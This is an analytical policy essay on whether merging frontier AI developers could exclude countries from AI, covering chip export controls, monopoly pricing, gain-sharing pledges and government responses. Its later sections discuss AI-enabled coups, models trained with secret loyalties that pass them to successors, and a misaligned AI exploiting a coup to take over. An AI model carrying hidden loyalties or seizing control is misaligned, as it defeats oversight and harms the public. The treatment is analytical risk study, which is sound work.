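*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It also cites projections that the cost of hardware for the largest computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, an amount few countries could afford alone.

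According to the blueprint, countries without frontier AI face a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that relies on foreign models may lose access to them or get worse terms later, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. Seven months after the blueprint appeared, the American order of June 2026 showed that even friendly countries could suddenly be cut off.

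The percentages are rough. The blueprint's chart shows China with computing power equal to 231,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investment site, forecasts the equivalent of 1.7 million by the end of 2026. Computing power could hardly grow that much in 14 months, so the earlier count was probably much too low. Counting computing power by location can also mislead, because about 23% of China's supply is in other countries.

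Cloud companies, rather than the laboratories, own much of the American 75% of computing power and use it to serve many other customers. A merged laboratory could exclude others from that computing power only while its contracts lasted and it could keep paying.

### American export controls in December 2026

The American government can do much more than any AI developer to stop other countries from getting chips. Its export controls cover many chips that companies make abroad with American technology, so they affect TSMC as well as Nvidia.

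US policy on exporting advanced chips has changed direction several times. The government restricted sales to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced worldwide licence requirements, but the Trump administration declined to enforce them. About a year ago President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains.

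Those sales need licences. Under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and the seller must show that the order will not divert factory capacity from American customers. According to Reuters, the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Those chips may not all have been delivered, but the number is large compared with the 1.7 million in the estimate of China's total.

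A new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it covers chips in data centres anywhere in the world if they provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Suppliers need a licence to exceed the limit, which equals about 750 H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

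The rule also closes some obvious loopholes. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by paying someone else to train its model, because the rule applies to more than the direct customer.

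Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. The stated aim is to stop chips reaching China, but the exemption also helps American companies keep the income from these data centres.

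The rule may affect China less than its reach suggests. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* expects China to add the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s in 2027, about half of them through remote access, and cites an expert who thinks the rule could cut the remote portion roughly in half. China would then end 2027 with the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s instead of 3 million, around 11% less. The article also reports that several Chinese laboratories now take a year or more between releases, up from six months, which suggests that the shortage already matters.

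Smuggling weakens the controls further. In March American prosecutors charged three people with a scheme to send about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers containing Nvidia chips. Huang had long denied there was evidence of smuggling, but admitted to the Senate on 3 December that it happens. The new rule may also face legal trouble, because it covers services that foreign companies sell abroad. The Commerce Department previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

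The same rule abolished the export category that the Biden administration had created for model weights. So in December 2026 the United States had detailed standing rules for chips, but had recently controlled models through a letter to a single company.

### Rules that keep newcomers out

Established developers could also raise the cost of entry by helping to write the rules. Suppose a model needs a safety audit that costs $10 million. Anthropic takes in that much in little more than an hour at its current revenue, while a startup that has raised $50 million would have to spend a fifth of its money before making a sale.

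An audit may be worth its cost if it prevents a disaster. But the companies that choose the test can choose one that suits their own methods. For example, a standard might require developers to monitor every user, which a company that publishes its model's weights cannot do. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that influences a safety threshold also influences when a competitor may release its model.

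An American court case shows how this can happen. In 1980 a private association was due to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, in its widely used electrical code. Makers of steel conduit, who argued that plastic was a fire risk, recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as protected lobbying, even though many governments routinely turned the code into law.

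A newcomer can ignore a voluntary standard unless governments, insurers or large customers insist on it, in which case it can be nearly as powerful as a law. A licensing requirement is stronger because it makes selling without a licence illegal. Only a government can impose one, and it has no force in countries that don't adopt it.

A well-designed standard can avoid much of the danger. It can set out the result a developer must achieve, such as refusing to help make biological weapons, and let the developer choose how to achieve it. It can exempt models too weak to do serious harm, and public money can pay for tests that small companies can't afford. The testers and the people who hear appeals should not work for the developer's competitors. The American Commerce Department's testing institute has carried out more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*,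 so independent testing is practical.

Exempting small developers is risky, because a cheap model distilled from a stronger one might still be dangerous. Basing the exemption on what a model can do, rather than on its developer's size or spending, would be safer, but someone would then have to test the small models too. Open-weight developers would still find some requirements hard to meet. If a model is too dangerous to publish, even a fair standard would exclude it, so an excluded developer would not necessarily have been treated unfairly.

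American companies also have little official guidance on how far they may cooperate. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on replacements in February 2026. *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that one research group, ICLE, proposed lenient treatment for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would probably exceed that share by far.

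### Could a developer disable its rivals' hardware?

Force would be the most direct way to stop others from building AI. A developer could in principle damage rivals' data centres through cyberattacks or sabotage.

A combined developer would need more than an ordinary lead to disable its rivals, because its attack would have to succeed in many places, under different owners and in different countries, before the defenders understood what was happening. If it had to disable ten data centres and had an independent 90% chance at each, it would have only about a 35% chance of disabling them all. The survivors would know they were under attack, and the owners of the damaged sites could order new chips. To keep rivals out, the developer would have to keep attacking or take control of the chip factories.

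A combined developer that attacked its rivals would also be committing serious crimes in a country whose government could arrest its managers and cut off its electricity. An attack on Chinese data centres could start a war. Yudkowsky's example assumed an AI so far ahead that nobody could resist it. A developer with a lead of months over competent rivals would risk losing everything for a temporary gain.

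A state can also use law and force to seize hardware on its territory, block shipments and threaten other governments. It may gain better ways to track chips after they are sold. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in, and Reuters reports that Congress may require such checks, a requirement Nvidia opposes. The software doesn't disable chips, but knowing where they are would make many forms of enforcement easier. A merged laboratory would have this information only if chip companies or governments shared it.

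### What would need a government's help?

On its own, a merged developer could keep its best models for its own use, sell weaker ones, refuse to supply particular competitors and stop publishing research. It could also reserve a large share of next year's chips if its investors agreed to pay. It could do most of this within weeks, and the effect on customers would be immediate.

A combined developer could not stop TSMC from making chips for someone else, stop Meta from selling a competing model, or make its own safety standard compulsory. A pact between separate developers would be weaker still, because its members might need the government to protect them from antitrust law before they could jointly refuse a customer. Neither could deny a country the means to build AI unless the United States controlled exports and the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan cooperated or gave in to American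 pressure.

China would be harder to exclude even then, because it makes some of its own chips. Huawei expects to have its next AI chip ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

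## Who would receive the economic gains?

A country that loses access to the best models may still earn money from them if its pension funds own shares in the company that makes them. A country is more likely to have access without sharing in the income, because a merged developer would usually have a reason to keep the income but no reason to refuse customers.

### Why a monopolist usually sells

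A company gives up profit when it turns away a customer who would pay more than the cost of serving them. Suppose one developer has the only capable AI model. Serving a customer costs $20 a month, and at a monthly price of p dollars, (120 − p) thousand people would subscribe. At a price of $20, there would be 100 thousand subscribers. The model would be worth $5 million a month more to them than it costs to provide, which is the most that buyers and seller can gain between them.

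At a price of p dollars, the developer earns (p − 20) × (120 − p) thousand dollars, which is highest when p is 70. It then has 50 thousand customers and makes $2.5 million, half of the maximum total gain. Most of those customers would have paid more than $70, so they gain $1.25 million, or a quarter. The remaining quarter is lost because another 50 thousand people would pay more than $20 but less than $70, so they don't buy.

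If the developer knew exactly what the model was worth to each customer and could charge that much, it would serve all 100,000 and take the whole $5 million. Nobody would be shut out, but the customers would be no better off than if the model did not exist.

An older model from a competitor limits what the developer can charge. If the older model is worth $30 a month less to every customer and sells at its cost of $20, nobody will pay more than $50 for the leading model, and the buyers' gain almost doubles.

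| Who sells, and how | Seller gains | Buyers gain | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal competitors, at cost | $0 | $5.00m | $0 |
| One developer, at one price | $2.50m | $1.25m | $1.25m |
| One developer, with an older rival model on sale | $2.10m | $2.45m | $0.45m |
| One developer, charging each buyer the full value | $5.00m | $0 | $0 |
| One developer, refusing to sell | $0 | $0 | $5.00m |

These figures leave out the cost of training, which the seller has to recover from its gains.

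No seller knows the most that each customer would pay, but AI developers can get closer than most. Anthropic charges mainly by usage and calls this its "pay-for-intelligence" model, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so a bank that gets a lot of work out of Claude pays far more than a student. About 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over twelve months, and companies that spend this much usually negotiate their own terms. They also have some bargaining power, since five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warned investors that large customers could spend less or leave. After a merger, those customers would have fewer developers to switch to.

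A monopolist might still refuse to sell if it had a better use for its chips. If the chips that serve one customer would be worth $80 a month to the developer's own research, the real cost of serving that customer is $80 instead of $20. The best price rises to $100, and only 20 thousand people subscribe. If the chips would be worth more than $120, the developer does best to sell to nobody. This could matter soon, because in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement.

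### How much do innovators usually keep?

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the benefit of new technology had gone to the companies that introduced it. He counted profits from innovation beyond a normal return on the money invested and the risk taken, which he called Schumpeterian profits after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

When an innovation lowers a company's costs, the company can leave its price unchanged and keep the whole saving if nobody can copy the innovation. If everyone copies it immediately, the price falls by the whole saving and customers get the benefit. Nordhaus worked out how profits should move with productivity between these extremes, then estimated where American nonfarm business had fallen in that range since the Second World War.

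*Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept about 7% of the gain from an innovation at first and that this share shrank by about 20% a year. After nine years it would be below 1%, although the saving from the innovation continued. Over the whole life of an innovation, the innovators' share came to about 2.2%. The 7% and 20% figures give this result if people discount future gains at about 9% a year. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

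Nordhaus used his estimate to explain the dot-com bubble. He imagined that the internet and computer companies of the late 1990s had tripled their productivity growth, from 5% to 15% a year. If they kept 90% of the benefit, their market value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept something close to the usual 2%, the rise was not justified. He called the investors' mistake the alchemist fallacy, because an alchemist who learned to make gold cheaply would soon drive down its price.

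The same arithmetic gives AI investors reason to worry. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If that valuation were all profit from innovation, and Anthropic kept 2.2% of the benefit, its innovations would have to be worth about $68 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. Investors may expect benefits that large, they may expect Anthropic to keep a much bigger share than innovators usually do, or they may be wrong.

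But 2.2% is an average for a whole economy, in which most companies face competitors who copy them. A merged developer that nobody could copy for two years should keep a much larger share of the gains. Nordhaus also left out normal returns on investment, so even his typical innovator earned more than 2.2% in total.

### Why AI might be different

The customers in Nordhaus's data gained from new technology mostly by paying lower prices while still earning a living. But AI might replace the work that provides their income.

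Suppose a company pays an accountant $100 for a job that an AI model can do at a cost of $5. If several developers compete, the price falls to about $5 and the company saves $95. A monopolist could charge $95, leaving the company with $5 in savings and the monopolist with $90 in profit. Competition between developers therefore determines whether customers or shareholders get most of the gain. The accountant loses $100 either way, less whatever they can earn doing something else.

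A country that sells office work abroad, as India and the Philippines do, can lose income even if it has full access to the same AI as its clients. Those clients might switch to an AI service from California, and the wages that used to go to workers in Manila would become revenue for the developer.

A developer could also use its model to compete with its customers. Suppose the model would let a drug company earn an extra $100 million a year. If the developer could charge nearly $100 million for it, it would have little reason to develop drugs itself. If it could charge only $50 million, it might make up to $50 million more by developing the drugs itself, less whatever it spent on staff, equipment and learning the trade. A developer that can't charge customers the full value therefore has more reason to compete with them. Once it is competing with them, it may also profit from refusing to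 sell them the model.

Korinek and Vipra, writing for INET, also worry that a company dominant in one part of the industry could use its power there to gain an unfair advantage in another. Programming tools are a small example. Anthropic's Claude Code competes with Cursor, which depends partly on Claude. Yet when OpenAI withdrew from Cursor, Anthropic offered Cursor more capacity. Anthropic would have lost sales by cutting off Cursor's users, because they could still switch to another developer's models. A merged developer would lose fewer sales because those users would have fewer alternatives.

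Entering most industries is slower than entering software. A drug company needs clinical trials and regulators' approval, and a carmaker needs factories. Until AI can provide these quickly, AI developers will probably make more money by selling to existing companies than by trying to replace them.

### What prices and revenue show so far

The price of AI has fallen quickly. According to INET, OpenAI cut the cost of generating output by 92% between March 2023 and October 2024, or about fivefold a year, while its models improved.

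Estimates of how quickly the price of a fixed level of AI capability falls vary widely. Epoch AI calculated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech estimated a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Customers who need a model to be reliable at many kinds of work may save less than these figures suggest.

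Customers' bills can also stay the same or rise while these prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to use. If the price per word falls tenfold but a reasoning model writes ten times as many words, the task costs the same. An index of what people pay per task can therefore differ sharply from an index of the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score.

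Prices would probably keep falling after a merger, but more slowly. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold annual fall in prices to better algorithms, which would continue to lower a merged developer's costs. But the developer would not have to pass on the whole saving to customers. In the subscription example, if the cost of serving a customer fell from $20 to $10, competitors would cut their price by $10, while a monopolist would cut its price by only $5.

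The developers' revenue has grown faster than prices have fallen. Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that it took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. The 2026 figures are interim and unaudited.

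OpenAI's figures are also unaudited, and they are less certain because they come from unnamed sources. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* relays an October Reuters report that OpenAI had told investors its revenue was running at $50 billion a year and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, though Axios had reported in September that the annual rate was already near $70 billion. Together, the two companies' revenue probably equals about a thousandth of world economic output.

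Very little of this is profit yet. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.9 billion, or 55% of its revenue, on computing power and infrastructure, including chips, data centres and electricity. Financial Express reports an operating loss of $693 million, although by Anthropic's own adjusted measure it made a profit of $1.6 billion. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss came from an accounting charge, because the company's rising value made the shares it owed to investors more expensive.

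Competition still matters a great deal to these companies. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter partly because customers disliked several of its models. OpenAI had cut prices on its cheaper models and told investors it might cut prices further. A merger of the two would remove much of the pressure to make models customers like or to lower prices.

### Would trade still help people who own no AI?

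The usual reason for optimism about countries without AI is comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Suppose the leading country can use an hour of a data centre and its robots to make 100 designs or 20 meals, while a worker in a poorer country can make 1 design or 2 meals in an hour. The leader is better at both, but it gives up 5 designs for each meal it makes, while the poorer country gives up only half a design. If they trade one meal for two designs, the worker can make 2 meals in an hour and exchange them for 4 designs, instead of making 1 design. The leader can exchange its 100 designs for 50 meals, instead of making 20.

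The leader and a poorer country would both gain at any price between half a design and five designs per meal, but comparative advantage doesn't determine the price within that range. If the leader can choose among a hundred poorer countries that all sell meals, it can offer slightly more than half a design per meal and keep nearly all the gain. The poorer countries would do better if they bargained together or could buy designs from a second supplier.

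The principle also compares trade with no trade, which is a low standard. It doesn't guarantee that workers will earn as much as they did before AI, or even enough to live on. If robots can make a meal for 10 cents, a cook who makes two an hour can't earn more than 20 cents an hour from cooking, even if cooking is what the cook does best compared with a machine.

Wages could stay much higher if robots and computing power remained scarce. If a robot could earn its owner $50 an hour designing chips, the owner would lose that income by using it to cook, so people would still get paid to cook. How long this lasts depends on how quickly the owners of AI can build more robots and computing power, and on whether data centres and robots push up the price of the land and energy that people need.

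Horses are a discouraging precedent for workers. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still work, but most horses' work was worth less than their feed. People are in a stronger position because they can own property, vote and change jobs. But if wages fell, a government that relies on taxing them would become poorer too.

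Trade gives a government bargaining power only if losing its country's exports would hurt the other side. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and a country with rare minerals may have some bargaining power too. A country that mainly exports services AI can now provide has much less bargaining power, even if its trade with the leader continues.

### Promises to share the gains

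Anyone with savings can already buy a claim on some of the income. Anthropic's seven founders own only about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers, and investors bought more than $81 billion of its shares in November. Foreign pension funds and governments can also buy shares. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Other shareholders therefore have little control over what the company does with its profits. People and governments without savings would need someone to give them a share.

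*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that companies promise, before they become enormously rich, to give away part of any extreme profit. Under its illustrative scale, a company would give away 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of any profits above 10%.

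World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A company with profits of $6 trillion would owe about 16% of them, or a little under $1 trillion. A company with profits below $120 billion would owe nothing, so the promise would be almost free for Anthropic or OpenAI today. That is the main attraction of the idea, since a company may agree to give up money it doesn't expect to make.

If the promise were a binding contract, whoever was due the money could sue. The company might try to avoid paying by moving its profits to another business. A merger could create a similar problem, because a buyer that took only the developer's staff and technology might not take on its promises. A court can make a company pay only if the government will enforce the judgment. A developer would owe the most once it was powerful enough to defy its government, and it could then refuse to pay.

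**An international project** could give countries shares from the start. In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan for Forethought, the United States would own 52% of the project, the other founders 15%, and later investors up to 23%, with votes allocated by ownership. The last 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. These countries would also get cheap but restricted access to the models.

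Suppose the project made $1 trillion a year and paid it all out, and about 185 countries qualified for the 10%. Nigeria would receive roughly $1.8 billion, or about $8 per person. The United States would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person. Cheap access to the models might be worth far more to Nigerians than the dividend, but the project could withdraw that access.

The founders could try to enforce their claims with the plan's kill switches and divided weights, or by withholding chipmaking equipment. But shutting down a data centre over an unpaid dividend would also stop the income that funds the dividend. Countries that held only part of the 10% would have none of these powers. MacAskill's examples of major decisions don't include paying out profits, so the United States might be able to decide alone to reinvest everything.

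The timing also favours the United States. Members would negotiate a permanent agreement within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner, and by then the other countries might have little left to bargain with. The original Intelsat is a more hopeful precedent, since the American share fell from about 61% in 1964 to well under half as more countries joined and used the satellites. But Intelsat's other members could still threaten to launch their own satellites. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) reports that most of this work is unfinished and that the organisation no longer plans to pursue it.

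**Anthropic's share pledge** is the most concrete of the three because it concerns a company that already exists. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. At the November valuation, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests the fund might make large donations to charities or give money directly to particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

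The board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic had not disclosed that baseline when it announced the fund. A tenfold rise could bring the fund to as much as 15% of the shares if each 50% is measured from the previous step, or 41% if each is measured from the original baseline.

Anthropic plans to put a 5% stake in itself into a public benefit fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. It would own the fund outright, and three days after the announcement it had not said who would oversee the fund or who would benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, complained that Anthropic had put 20% of its equity into a company it controls,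 according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. He was right about control, but the 20% also includes the founders' promise to give away 80% of their own shares and a programme that matches employees' donations, according to The Straits Times.

An unemployed accountant in Manila could not sue if the fund never paid out. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against its stated mission and the interests of people the company affects. But Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* notes that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Under Delaware law, stockholders in a listed company must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue to enforce the balancing duty. A foreign government could afford that, but it would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had weighed these interests wrongly, and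 judges give directors a lot of freedom.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, could put more pressure on the board. It elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth. But the fourth needs approval from a committee that the founders are expected to control, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

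If Anthropic merged with a larger company, the new owners might keep the fund, but nothing announced so far would clearly require them to. Anthropic could make the promise much harder to break by giving the shares to an independent foundation, which would own them whatever Anthropic's board later decided.

A government can claim a share of the gains without relying on a company's promise. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Congress could require companies to contribute, and the tax authorities and courts could enforce this. But Congress answers to American voters, so people in other countries could still be left out.

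## How would governments respond?

A merged developer would have its staff and most of its data centres in particular countries, and its home government could block the merger, allow it, order it or take over the resulting company. For the developers most likely to merge, that is the US government.

### The American position in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

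*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but they have no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Under the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is much closer to what Mark Zuckerberg wanted than to the coordinated pacing that Dario Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier.

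On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The force has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. It will also recommend better ways to respond to AI incidents under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

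US officials' statements give little reason to expect government help with a pact. Trump argues that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." Andrew Ferguson, one of the force's leaders, dismissed the developers' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging". Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

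The administration wants several American companies to compete and each to look after its own safety. But wanting to beat China could also become a reason for a merger, if officials decided that pooling compute would speed up American AI development. American policy has changed quickly before. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June for officials to examine frontier models before release, then apparently went in the other direction in September. Also in June, the administration barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models within hours.

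### How a government could make a merger

An American president could support a pact between AI developers without waiting for Congress. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president who finds a threat to national defence sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, and it gives those companies a legal defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. It could also cover an agreement on the pace of AI development, though a president who opposes slowing down has no reason to use it that way.

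Taking companies over is harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize them without authority from Congress. A government can also pressure companies through military contracts, export licences and permits for data centres.

The United States has arranged a merger to keep foreigners out of a new technology before. In 1919 the Navy didn't want Marconi, a British company, to control long-distance radio, so officials persuaded General Electric not to sell Marconi its best transmitters. General Electric then created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American business and pooled the patents of the main American companies. RCA dominated radio at home but could not shut out European companies, which had their own patents. By 1921 it was sharing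 the South American market with British, French and German firms. In 1930 the Justice Department sued to break up the arrangement the Navy had encouraged, and two years later General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their stakes in RCA.

The best-known modern story of a government-ordered merger is in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. China moves first and gathers its leading researchers and much of its compute into a single project. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States slows down to make its AI safer. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain, the fictional leading firm, and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

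This merger can happen even if the owners of the five companies expect no profit from it, and they can't defect because they have lost the chips they would need. But if effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, multiplying OpenBrain's share by 2.5 saves it only a little over four months. The government might spend some of those months in court, and it could not force the researchers at the five companies to work for OpenBrain.

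By the end of the slowdown in the scenario, a small committee of officials and executives controls the most capable AI in the world, and some of its members are tempted to keep that control. The scenario illustrates how quickly a merger meant to make AI safer could change who holds power, but it isn't evidence that any of this will happen.

### Who would control whom?

People who want to seize power have always needed many soldiers and officials to obey them, and any of these people can refuse, delay or warn somebody. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers and police officers deliberately carried out their orders slowly, which helped the National Assembly to meet and vote down the decree within hours.

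In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. If a plot needs 300 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 5%. If AI can do the work of all but five of them, that chance rises to about 95%. Using a million copies of one AI system wouldn't restore the check, because the copies would probably all make the same choice.

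Davidson and colleagues are worried about three things in particular:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems built to follow that person's orders, whatever the law says.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on, and an army could end up using a compromised system without knowing it.
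- **Exclusive access.** A few people could be the only ones able to use AI that is very good at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

Merging the developers would increase all three dangers. A government that wanted loyal AI would need to pressure only one supplier. A saboteur who tampered with one model would affect every customer, and nobody outside the project would have similarly strong AI to help them notice the problem or resist it.

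Most of the proposed remedies spread knowledge and control among more people. Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, even when the developer's own managers ask. Outside experts should test for secret loyalties, and security should be strong enough to stop senior insiders from tampering with a model. Several independent institutions should know what the best systems can do and have access to them. Governments should write rules for their own use of AI. They should also buy it from more than one company, so that no single developer supplies most of the army, though this becomes impossible once the developers have merged.

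One objection is that a coup has to succeed in the physical world. Until robots can replace soldiers, even someone with a brilliant AI adviser needs armed people, who can refuse to take part. Davidson and colleagues' argument doesn't depend entirely on robots, since a leader could also weaken courts and elections gradually, as several elected leaders have done without AI. Still, the most dramatic version of the risk may come later than the first very capable models.

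It is also hard to build an AI that refuses illegitimate orders. Governments and their opponents often disagree about what is legitimate, sometimes until a court decides months later. Generals won't want a system that might refuse a lawful order in battle. And people who worry about losing control of AI are trying to avoid systems that act on their own judgment about who should hold power.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that an attempted coup could give a misaligned AI its best chance to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power and could hardly ask other people, who might expose the plot, to supervise it. If so, protecting against coups also helps protect against AI that nobody controls.

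For now, the American government has more power than the developers. It can arrest their managers, and in June 2026 it showed that it can switch off their products. But it knows less about AI than they do. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, and his task force will depend on the companies for much of its information. If a merged developer supplied the AI that analysed intelligence, wrote software for the army and advised ministers, officials might struggle to act against the developer without its help. If there were competing suppliers, the government could ask one company to check another's work.

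### What could excluded countries do?

**China** would be the hardest country to shut out because it has its own frontier developers and chip industry. It could merge its developers too, as it does in *AI 2027* before the Americans merge theirs. It could also offer open-weight models to the countries the Americans had cut off, which would weaken the exclusion and improve China's relations with those countries. And it can retaliate outside AI. In October 2025, Beijing announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Within weeks it suspended the controls for a year, in a deal in which the United States lowered some tariffs and paused a new export rule.

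The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about sharing control of it. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. But four days after the announcement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews. The incident channel could still be valuable, because it would let one side explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

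**The European Union** can restrict access to one of the world's richest markets. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model. The Commission can also block mergers between foreign companies that do business in Europe. In 2001 it stopped General Electric from buying Honeywell, although both companies were American and the American authorities had approved the deal. Member countries can also act alone. Italy blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and within a month OpenAI made changes to satisfy the regulator.

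These powers work against a developer that wants to sell in Europe. If a combination had already decided to keep its best models from Europeans, a ban on selling to them would not deter it. Europe's influence is therefore greatest before the exclusion starts, while the developers still need revenue from European customers to pay for their chips.

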